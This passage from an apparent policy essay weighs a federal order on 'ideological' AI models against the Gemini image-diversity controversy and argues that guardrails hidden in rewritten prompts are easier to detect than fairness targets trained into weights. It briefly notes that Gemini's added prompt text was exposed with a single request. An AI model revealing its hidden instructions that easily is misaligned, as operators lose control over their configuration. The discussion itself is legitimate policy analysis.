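The order covers models that answer in natural language, so it is unclear how far it applies to a stand-alone image generator. It applies to federal purchasing and does not stop companies from selling other models to the public. Still, a developer that wants one model for all its customers has a reason to avoid a target that officials might call ideological. Supporters can argue that the government should not pay for systems that distort history. Opponents can answer that a model strongly skewed toward White men is not neutral either, and that the order does not specify what mix of people a neutral model would draw for "a dentist".

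The order makes an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. Some critics of Gemini wanted similar openness. The Decoder (2024) reported that the programmer John Carmack called for companies to publish guardrails like Gemini's. Disclosure would not settle which target is right, but it would let users and buyers object to a specific one. It matters more for fairness rewards than for rewritten prompts, because Gostev could expose the words Gemini added with a single request, while a target trained into a model's weights can be detected only by analyzing hundreds of pictures.
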